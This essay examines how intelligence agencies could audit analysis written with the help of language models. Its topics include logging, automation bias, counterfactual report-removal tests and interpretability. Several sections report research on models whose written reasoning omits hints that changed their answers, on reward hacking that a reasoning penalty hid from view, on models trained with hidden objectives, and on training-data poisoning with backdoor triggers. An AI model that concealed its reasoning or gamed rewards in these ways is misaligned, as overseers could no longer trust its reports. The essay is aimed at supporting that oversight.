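An analyst who fills in a matrix after reaching a conclusion can easily make the matrix fit that conclusion. A language model makes this even easier, because it can produce a tidy matrix for any conclusion in seconds. Auditors therefore need to know when each entry was made.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, the July 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, proposes that analysts' everyday tools record their judgments as structured data while they work. These judgments would include how reliable a source is, how credible its information is, how much weight the information deserves and how it bears on other events. The software would attach each entry to a persistent record of its subject, such as a particular person or factory, alongside judgments from months earlier.

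In the driving case, the entry for the phone call might say that a search for the contact's number found it, that the analyst rated the recording as authentic, and that they assumed the subject didn't expect a listener. If the analyst later changed their mind, they would add a new entry without changing the old one. The essay requires this because analysts would otherwise soften their judgments in hindsight, and the agency later scores those judgments against events. If the subject turned out to have staged the call, the agency could trace the error to the assumption about the listener and look up every other case in which analysts had treated a call as genuine.

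The essay treats a model's account of itself as unreliable, so the record should identify a person behind every judgment. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025), a paper on software for exploring data, suggests that its design could be used in a similar way, to track an analyst's reasoning from the first hypothesis to the final judgment.

The proposal is attractive, but it comes from people who build such systems, and it has no long track record yet. Scoring requires knowing the outcome, but an agency may never learn whether a suspect knew about surveillance. A weight of 0.7 also looks more precise than the reasoning behind it. People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable even when sincere.

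The essay's plan to replace publication dates with continuous analysis that customers could query at any time would also complicate audits. Investigators usually need to know what a decision-maker had been told on a given day. Without a fixed document to consult, the agency would have to save every answer each customer received, along with the analysts' judgments at that moment.

### Automatic comments on a draft

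Steven Rieber, who trained analysts in structured techniques at ODNI, told DefenseScoop (*IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*) that the techniques took more effort than busy people could spare. He later managed REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), an IARPA program to develop software that comments on a draft at the push of a button. On its *REASON* page, IARPA compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning, and says it is not meant to write reports.

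IARPA's *REASONBAA Amendment2 QandA*, written for bidders in 2023, describes three components that the research teams had to build. The first searches a collection of documents for up to eight pieces of evidence that the draft doesn't cite. The second identifies up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. It has to distinguish good reasoning from reasoning that is merely well written or persuasive, which is also the hardest part of auditing text from a language model. The third turns the results into comments for the analyst.

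IARPA planned about 25 test problems for each component in each round. The unclassified documents would include at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets, and government testers would also retrain and run the software on classified material. To score the search for evidence, testers would look for missing items by hand and add any good ones that the competing systems found. The score would favor relevant items near the top of the list and discount repetition. In the usual form of this measure, the item in position *i* contributes:

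relevance / log₂(*i* + 1)

The total is then divided by the best possible total. An item counts in full if it is ranked first but only 32 percent if it is ranked eighth, which is sensible if analysts tend to read the first few comments and stop. A system loses no points for missing something that the testers and all the other systems also missed.

In a final exam for each phase, individuals would write reports, and raters would score them on sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. Including assumptions is welcome. But raters often disagree on these standards when they score reports, so the result will depend on how many raters IARPA used.

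No published results from these tests have turned up, and IARPA's page lists none. That doesn't mean the program failed, because proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases were to last 24 and 18 months, so even on schedule the work would finish in late 2026 at the earliest. IARPA said there was "no guarantee of success" when it announced the program in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023).

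The announcement uses Curveball to show why such a tool is needed. REASON might well have helped by showing that most of the reports on mobile plants came from one man, or by finding the satellite images of the wall. It would not have found a warning that someone gave over lunch, because it can only search documents.

REASON is meant to improve reports, but comments like these could also help an auditor with one of the hardest questions, which is whether an analyst never found a contrary report or read it and dismissed it. The auditor can't tell from endnotes, but can if the software records that it displayed the report at 10:14 and that the analyst dismissed the comment at 10:15.

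### What to save when a person responds to a machine

Such a record needs several entries for each suggestion, and each of them can mislead.

| Entry | What an auditor can learn from it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion as it appeared, with the time and its place on the screen | The analyst had a chance to see it | Whether they read it |
| Accepted, changed or rejected, with the text before and after | Which words came from the model | Whether accepting it meant agreeing with it |
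| Time spent and sources opened | A very fast approval involved no real check | Whether a slow one did |
| The reason given | The argument that the analyst was willing to put their name to | Whether that argument persuaded them |
| The analyst's own view before the suggestion appeared | How far their view moved afterwards | Whether it would have moved anyway |

The timing entry is more useful for catching bad reviews than for confirming good ones. At a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 300-word paragraph takes 72 seconds to read. An analyst who approved it in four seconds hadn't read it, unless they had already seen it somewhere else. But a review time of five minutes doesn't show that the analyst read the paragraph carefully, because they may have been doing something else.

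The amount of text a single click covers also matters. A 300-word paragraph may contain fifteen statements, and clicking "accept" once creates a single log entry for all of them. Analysts would not tolerate fifteen clicks per paragraph in most documents. An agency could reasonably ask them to approve each key judgment and each decision to dismiss contrary evidence separately, and let them approve the rest in larger pieces.

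The rate at which an analyst accepts a tool's suggestions is easy to compute, but it doesn't show how carefully the analyst checked them. Suppose a tool makes 200 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and two analysts each accept 180. One accepts all the good suggestions and rejects all the bad ones. The other approves 90 percent without reading them, and so would on average accept 18 of the 20 errors. To tell the two analysts apart, an agency needs to know which suggestions were wrong. It could plant some wrong ones itself, much as airport security services project images of fictitious weapons into the bags on a screener's display. The agency would have to remove every planted error before the assessment went out.

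### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people tend to approve errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans, supposedly from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists handled wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

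Adding an explanation to an AI's answer often doesn't help people reject the answer when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people. Those participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

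Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested an exit. On difficult mazes, people relied less on wrong suggestions if the explanation let them spot the mistake without solving the whole maze. A link to the exact passage in a surveillance report gives an intelligence analyst a similarly quick way to check a claim, whereas checking a fluent paragraph about why the driving was evasive takes about as much work as doing the analysis. Even a link helps only if the analyst opens it, and models often cite pages that don't support their claims.

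Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's advice. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that chooses software based on what analysts like may end up with a less effective design.

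Asking analysts for a first judgment also lets the auditor compare it with their final one. However, in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded their own judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. An agency might therefore reserve this step for key judgments, where having an independent human view is worth occasionally losing good advice.

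Few of these participants were doing anything like intelligence analysis, which takes weeks and often has no known correct answer, so it would be unwise to apply the percentages to analysts. Dstl's researchers found it hard to measure AI's effect on analysts directly, partly because too few were available for controlled trials. But the tendency to accept wrong advice has appeared in enough different settings that an agency should assume its analysts share it until its own tests show otherwise.

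### How the record can fail

If the software requires a reason for every rejected suggestion, analysts will soon learn which reasons it accepts. If "not relevant" is an option, they will choose it thousands of times. Analysts may even have a language model write the reasons, in which case the auditor will be reading the model's explanation of the disagreement instead of the analyst's. A short comment that refers to something specific, such as "same informant as the March report", is more useful than a page of general reasoning because an auditor can check it. Analysts will write more candidly if they don't expect the log to be used against them.

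Time pressure makes all this worse. Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst writing in the CIA's journal, argues that platforms that reward speed gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. On this view, an analyst who approves paragraphs unread may mean no harm and simply be keeping up. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier in the same journal, raises the opposite worry, that the agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change radically to meet their customers' demands. Both concerns count against a logging system that takes up much of an analyst's day. If recording a decision takes longer than making it, analysts will stop recording their decisions or stop making them carefully.

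Analysts may also use AI outside the official system. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and over half of the employees who used AI at work admitted hiding it and presenting its output as their own. Intelligence analysts work under much stricter rules, and their classified networks are separated from the internet, which makes it hard to paste a secret report into a public chatbot. But an analyst can ask a chatbot at home how people behave when they discover they are being followed, and bring a hypothesis to work the next morning. In the official log, the hypothesis will look like the analyst's own. Some of the work that, in Martin's description, policymakers delegate to an intelligence service would then have passed to an outside company without anyone else knowing.

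Rules that require analysts to cite AI tools depend on the analysts' honesty when they use an unapproved one, and software for detecting machine-written text can't detect a borrowed idea. The best protection is probably an approved tool good enough that analysts have little reason to use another. An agency could also ask analysts to note outside AI use in a sentence or two, as they might note a conversation with an academic, and not treat the admission as an offense.

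Even complete logging would miss some of the machine's influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. These participants wrote more in favor of that side, and a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had moved toward it. A log would have captured every phrase they accepted but not the change in their opinions. Similarly, an analyst who first sees the driving case in a summary headed "possible evasion" may delete the summary, write every word themselves, and still spend the week looking for evidence that the subject was trying to escape. The log should therefore include what the analyst saw before starting to write, even if none of it ends up in the text.

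## Finding out why a model reached its answer

Logs can show that a model suggested the word "evasively" and that an analyst kept it, but not why the model chose it over "erratically". The strongest version of the opacity claim is that nobody can ever find out. Whether that is true depends on what kind of explanation the auditor needs and what prevents the auditor from getting it.

### Three kinds of opacity

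Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or government, and the second is the examiner's lack of technical skill. The third is a mismatch between how people reason and how these systems compute, using enormous numbers of variables tuned by mathematical optimization. Because of this mismatch, even an expert with full access may be unable to explain why a model reached its answer.

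Calling a model a "black box" understates how much of the problem comes from vendors' secrecy. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how vendors treat the reasoning their models write before answering. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. Google's Vertex AI platform displays the full text in its console, but software that calls the model gets only a cryptographic signature. An agency whose analytic tools called the model this way would have no reasoning to put in its run log. It could avoid this by negotiating a different contract or by using a model whose files it holds.

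An agency can also fix a lack of skill, at some expense, by hiring people who understand the models or by giving its auditors tests that don't require reading code.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it actually did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

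The philosopher Paul Humphreys's strict definition, from 2009, calls a process essentially opaque to a person who, by nature, cannot know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The definition leaves open which elements matter. An engineer repairing the model may need to follow the arithmetic, but an auditor who wants to know whether a judgment depends on one informant does not. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) draws a related distinction between knowing the algorithm a system follows, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run. A good run log provides much of the third kind of knowledge, even if nobody can describe the algorithm the model learned.

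Design choices can remove most of the secrecy and much of the skill problem. They can't remove the mismatch from a language model, but they can make it worse. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal numerical states instead of words, which leaves no text to read. Training the monitoring software on translations of those states made up for the missing text in math problems but not in question answering, which is closer to intelligence work. An agency that expects audits should prefer a model that reasons in words, provided the text is useful to auditors.

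### Planting a hint

Researchers usually measure whether stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

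In the driving case, the hint might be a line saying that the division head believes the subject knows about the surveillance. If the model's judgment then moves from "roughly even" to "likely" but its reasoning discusses only the red lights, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of candor. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, those models mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

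Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose files are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the rates ran from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful. The kind of hint made a big difference:

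| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

By Claude's judgments, the models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, and least often acknowledged a supposed earlier answer or an expert's opinion. If this ordering is right, it is a concern for intelligence work, because an AI system in an intelligence agency will constantly encounter the agency's previous judgments and the views of senior people.

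But both the percentages and the order of the hints depend on who or what judges the texts. A second method, which started with a keyword search, put the overall rate at 82.6 percent instead of 69.7, and moved the professor's hint from second lowest to highest, at 97.3 percent. This is probably partly because a keyword search counts any mention of a professor's view, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. The supposed earlier answer stayed near the bottom, at 68.6 percent, so the evidence that models leave out previous judgments is stronger than the evidence about experts. By Claude's judgments, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double Anthropic's figure, and Young thinks this is partly because the hints were worded more explicitly. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the "switches" may have been ordinary variation in the model's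 output. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead.

Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Mentions appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and none of its answers, but in 72.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers. On average, an analyst who reads only the final answers would miss about two-thirds of the mentions, and so would an auditor whose agency had logged only those answers.

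### When written reasoning is informative anyway

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied to the Anthropic research in 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which argues that a model's written reasoning ("chain of thought", or CoT) is better understood as a scratchpad than as a confession. A model doesn't need to write about a hint it can use immediately, but if it has to work something out in several steps, it needs the scratchpad, and the steps should be visible there.

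METR tested this with math problems that a model had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice letters, so lucky guesses were unlikely. The researchers then added clues, some of which gave the answer directly, while others hid it behind a calculation or a riddle in an e-mail. In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

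A separate model then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy clues that the solver often didn't mention, presumably because the reasoning didn't include enough work to solve the problem without the clue.

These figures are impressive, but they come from problems where using a clue looks very different from doing the math, whereas an unsupported intelligence judgment can look just like a supported one. The models also ignored many clues until METR wrote an unusual prompt to make them use clues reliably, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

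The reply also implies that written reasoning is a poor place to look for a presumption, though it is a good place to look for a mistake in a long chain of inference, such as a timeline that doesn't add up. Assuming that someone who runs red lights is trying to escape takes no working out, so it resembles METR's easy clues, which a model can use without writing anything down. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark with a similar pattern, on which monitors had more trouble with a planted cue that mainly affected the final answer than with a condition that shaped the intermediate steps.

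### Penalizing what a model writes

A model's written reasoning can become less informative if training puts pressure on it. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an example. During training, a model may earn a high score through a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem, known as a reward hack. In one small run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

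The model learned to mention shortcuts less while taking more of them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

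The 61 percent is a count of words. If we count shortcuts instead, the reasoning still mentioned 63.6 percent of them at the end, down from 88.8 percent. But someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought its behavior had greatly improved when it had become worse.

Google gives this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. If an intelligence agency trained a model by scoring its reasoning against the tradecraft standards, the model might learn to write reasoning that graders like, regardless of what actually produced the judgment. Scoring only the finished text would be safer. Agencies should also ask vendors whether they scored the model's reasoning during training, since an auditor can't tell from the text.

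### Questioning a model with altered inputs

An auditor can test a model directly instead of relying on its explanation of its answer. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) makes this argument about hiring. If an employer rejects a woman, nobody can rerun the decision to see what would have happened had she been a man. An investigator can ask the employer, who may not know or may not say. With an algorithm, the investigator can change the applicant's sex, leave everything else the same, and compare the results. This doesn't require understanding the algorithm's internal workings, but it does require access to the algorithm and the data it used, so the paper stresses that the law has to make organizations keep both.

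Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of questioning for language models. Their system looks for odd behavior in a model's responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the model 30 times on each version, and counts how often the behavior occurs.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second number to a random number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses because the names "max" and "min", which suggest a range, misled it. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", without changing what the function did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

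In one of the stranger cases, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". An auditor of the driving case could similarly replace "wrong way down a one-way street" with "against the traffic" and see whether "evasively" still appears.

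A full investigation cost about one or two dollars. The researchers warn that many of their system's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead. But an edit can change more than one thing. If an auditor changes an informant's nationality, the informant's job and access may no longer make sense, and the model may be reacting to that inconsistency rather than to the nationality.

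Altered inputs can also test a model's stated reasons. If the model's stated reason for rejecting the drunk-driving explanation is that the file contained no record of earlier offenses, the auditor can add the court record and run the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on six fairly small models. The models chose between candidate answers and named a fact missing from the profile of a candidate they rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and, in a separate trial, an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

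In only one of three sets of trials did supplying the missing fact change the model's choice significantly more often than adding the irrelevant sentence. In another set, the irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile of the rival the model had named than when added to a profile it had not mentioned. An auditor who skipped the irrelevant-sentence control could easily mistake the effect of adding text for the effect of adding evidence. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the "missing" fact, as an auditor could discover just by reading it.

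### A source-removal test

The most useful change to make in an intelligence audit is to remove a report. Nobody can do this properly with an analyst, because telling people to disregard information doesn't undo its effects. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people invented scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after being told the scores were meaningless, people with high scores rated themselves as better at the task than people with low ones. An early report also influences how an analyst reads later ones. They may have trusted the second informant because he agreed with the first, and can't now read him as if they had never heard of the first. A new analyst could work from the file without that report, but any difference in the conclusion might be due to the change of analyst.

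A model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the system saves it, so each run can start with a different file. Suppose a system in the driving case has 40 source reports and judges it "likely" that the subject knows about the surveillance. Because the output varies, the auditor runs the system 20 times with all 40 reports, then 20 times with each report removed in turn, for a total of 820 runs across 41 conditions.

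| Reports given to the system | Runs | Runs that answered "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 20 | 18 |
| All except a neighbor's account | 20 | 5 |
| All except one of the other 39 | 780 | 14 to 20 in each set of 20 |

The neighbor reported that the subject asked about a van parked in their street. Without this report, the share of "likely" answers falls from 90 percent to 25 percent. If removing the report made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 15,000 tries. Because the auditor chose the report with the largest effect out of 40, a fair test multiplies that probability by 40, and the result is still less than 0.3 percent. The judgment therefore depends on the neighbor's report, and the auditor should find out how well placed the neighbor was to know what they reported.

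The smaller drops are much weaker evidence. Even if none of the other 39 reports mattered and the true rate stayed at 90 percent, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one set would contain 15 or fewer "likely" answers. Twenty runs per condition are enough to detect a report that the whole judgment depends on, but not one that contributes modestly. With the usual 5 percent level corrected for 40 comparisons, a count would have to fall to 7 or below to be statistically significant. An auditor who suspects a particular report should run that condition another hundred times.

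Cost is not much of an obstacle. If each report and each answer is about 1,000 tokens long, 820 runs would use some 32 million tokens of input and 0.8 million of output. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues quote for Anthropic's Opus model, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the runs would cost about $180. Long runs by agents that do their own searching would cost far more.

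The auditor has to choose where to remove the report from. Taking it out of the documents that reach the model tests how the model used it. Removing it from the database also lets the search return another document in its place, which tests what the agency would have concluded if it had never received the report. Either way, the auditor must also remove any summary, note or earlier draft that repeats the report's contents. To check that the model isn't just reacting to a shorter file, the auditor can replace the report with an irrelevant one of the same length, as in Rastogi's control.

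A judgment should depend on one report if that report is an authentic recording of the subject describing the surveillance team, so finding such dependence isn't in itself a criticism. The result also applies only to the system. An analyst who signed the judgment may have had other reasons, and removing the neighbor's account from the file won't reveal them.

### Reports that hide each other

Suppose the neighbor's account had reached the file twice, once from the surveillance team and once from a local police officer who had talked to the same neighbor. Both reports would mention the van, so the system would still have that information if it lost one of them.

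| Removed | "Likely" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The team's report | 17 |
| The police report | 18 |
| Both | 5 |

The judgment still depends on one person. The test ought to reveal this, but a careless version that checks one report at a time would suggest that neither report matters and that the judgment is well supported. The same repeated-informant problem inflated confidence that Iraq had mobile plants.

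If the provenance records show who the original informant was, the auditor can remove all the reports from one origin together. This also requires fewer runs. If the 40 reports come from 31 origins, the test needs 32 conditions and 640 runs.

Without good provenance records the auditor could try every pair, but 40 reports make 780 pairs, and 20 runs of each would mean 15,600 runs. Removing reports at random is more efficient. Suppose the auditor drops each report with a probability of one half, independently in every run, and none of the others matters. When the team's report is present, the system answers "likely" about 90 percent of the time. When it is absent, the police report is also absent in half the runs, so the rate is:

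(90% + 25%) / 2 = 57.5%

The same is true of the police report. Both now show a drop of more than 30 points, which would be easy to detect with a few hundred runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues used random removal in *ContextCite* (2024) to estimate which parts of a document a model had relied on. But removing half the file may change the problem so much that the results no longer apply to the full file.

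A removal test can show that two reports are interchangeable, but not whether one corroborates the other or merely repeats it. If two neighbors had independently heard the subject ask about the van, the table would be exactly the same, but the judgment would be stronger. The only way to establish whether there were two neighbors is to check the provenance records or ask someone.

### Reading a model's internal activity

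Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes text. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these down into simpler components, which researchers label with the concept each seems to represent. Newer tools are themselves language models. An activation oracle answers questions about a set of activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words.

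These tools have worked well for finding things that researchers had hidden. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders and other methods. The fourth team, which failed, could only prompt the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

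Ordinary behavior has proved much harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. In some trials, the predictor could also use one of the three tools. For either model in the main test, none of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the transcript alone, and switching to predictors from other companies did not help.

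The reason seems to be that the tools show what a model is representing but not what leads to what. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder usually covered both the cause and the behavior, but linked the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. A hidden goal stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. But in the driving case, the tools might well show that the model was representing both traffic violations and pursuit, which the auditor could have guessed.

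Tracing the links directly is possible but slow. The Anthropic researchers who studied the addition problem replaced parts of the model with simpler components and mapped how these affected one another. To check the map, they swapped the model's internal representation of Texas for that of California, and its answer about the state's capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. But they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were far shorter than a file of 40 source reports.

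Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that a monitor's success does not guarantee that internal analysis will succeed, or vice versa. In their test of hints from an authority, a monitor distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In their test on software vulnerabilities, they found internal evidence that the model represented the relevant information and that this influenced its output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common answer. An auditor who has only one of these kinds of evidence should not claim to have the other.

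Training a model to explain itself may not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and their predictions improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the study found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. Similarly, psychologists found that outsiders explained participants' choices about as well as the participants did. For now, an auditor with a limited budget should spend it on removing reports and rerunning the system.

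### What the model learned in training

What a model learned in training affects how it reads every report, and removing a report from the file does not remove that learning. It is the hardest source to cite, because the model stores it as numbers adjusted during training, not as documents with identifiers. The association between running red lights and fleeing may come from thousands of news stories, novels and film scripts, none of which states it as a rule.

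Tools that trace a model's output to its training data are far from providing the equivalent of an endnote. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens within seconds for passages that match a model's output word for word. It works for models from the Allen Institute for AI because the institute publishes their training data, which most leading developers do not. A match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that passage.

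Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular document had counted for more in training. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that typical outputs did not seem to come from memorizing a handful of passages. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that the passages with the most influence on a model's factual answers often did not state the fact. Ordinary keyword-based search was better at finding passages that did. The training document that supports a model's statement may therefore not be the one that helped to produce it.

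Even if an auditor found the right training documents, they couldn't easily test how those documents affected the answer. An auditor can remove a report from the file in a second, but testing a training document this way would require retraining the model without it, which is too expensive for large models.

Training can also lead a model to depart from its sources. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how three models reasoned about sources whose content their training inclined them to resist. A Claude Sonnet model justified departing from the source in 65.1 percent of its reasoning texts, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. When OpenAI's GPT-4o departed from the source, it usually didn't say so. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful to the source in 81.3 percent of cases. Intelligence analysts often need an accurate account of what a hostile government's propaganda claims,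 and a model that corrected the claims without saying so would mislead them.

A model's presumptions also create a security problem. In its sourcing rules, ODNI asks analysts to consider whether an adversary planted a source, but nobody can write a source descriptor for a model's presumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 documents planted in their training data could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The experiment doesn't show whether planting a slanted view of a foreign leader would be harder or easier.

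An auditor can still get some idea of how much a judgment depends on training. One test is to run the system with the question but no reports. If it answers "likely" in 9 of 20 runs, the model is inclined toward that answer before it receives any evidence. Another test is to replace the names of countries and leaders with invented ones and keep everything else the same. If the judgment changes, it depended on something the model had learned about the real ones. Changing the names won't expose a general assumption about how drivers behave, because that doesn't depend on any name. Comparing models from different developers might expose it, unless all the models learned the same assumption.

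These tests also become less reliable with time. The training data for a new model includes the finding that Iraq had no biological weapons in 2002, so using that model to rerun the 2002 estimate without Curveball's reports would show very little about what analysts could have concluded then. This is another reason for agencies to keep old models, whose training ended before anyone knew the outcome.

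Like models, analysts can't cite most of their background knowledge. But an auditor can ask an analyst where they served and what they read, and a colleague with different experience may challenge them. For a model, the practical substitute is to treat a statement as an assumption if no document in the file supports it. The software can mark the statement, and an analyst then has to find a source for it, defend it in their own name, or remove it.

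## What outside overseers can see and use

An auditor can run these tests only if someone provides the logs and access to the model. An agency's own staff can do much of the checking, but Congress, courts and inspectors general also need to rely on the result, and the agency controls almost everything they see. No outside overseer appears to have published an audit of an assessment that a language model helped to write. The closest precedents come from surveillance, where American overseers have spent years reviewing logged searches to check their legality rather than the quality of the analysis.

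### The FBI's searches of surveillance data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order, including their calls and messages with Americans. FBI staff can search the part of the collection that the FBI receives, using names, phone numbers or e-mail addresses. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be no broader than necessary. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures every year.

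The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the FBI's searches. Each week the FBI sends them its search logs. For a search about an American, the FBI must record the term, the date, the user and the user's written justification. The lawyers compare the term with the justification and the approval form, and e-mail the user if something is missing.

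Reviews like this revealed that FBI staff had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the 2020 protests. Both searches were "batch jobs", which run many terms under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

At first the logs did not include reasons. In 2018 the court found that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not make its staff explain in writing why a search for an American was justified. The FBI needed three attempts to fix this.

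| Year | What the user had to do | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Choose a reason from a menu, or write one, before viewing the results | The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts |
| 2021 | Write down the specific facts before viewing the results | Some staff found ways to view results without writing anything |
| 2023 | Write down the specific facts before running the search | The rule covers only searches that the user labels as being about an American |

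Before the 2023 change, one employee labeled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner in order to skip the justification.

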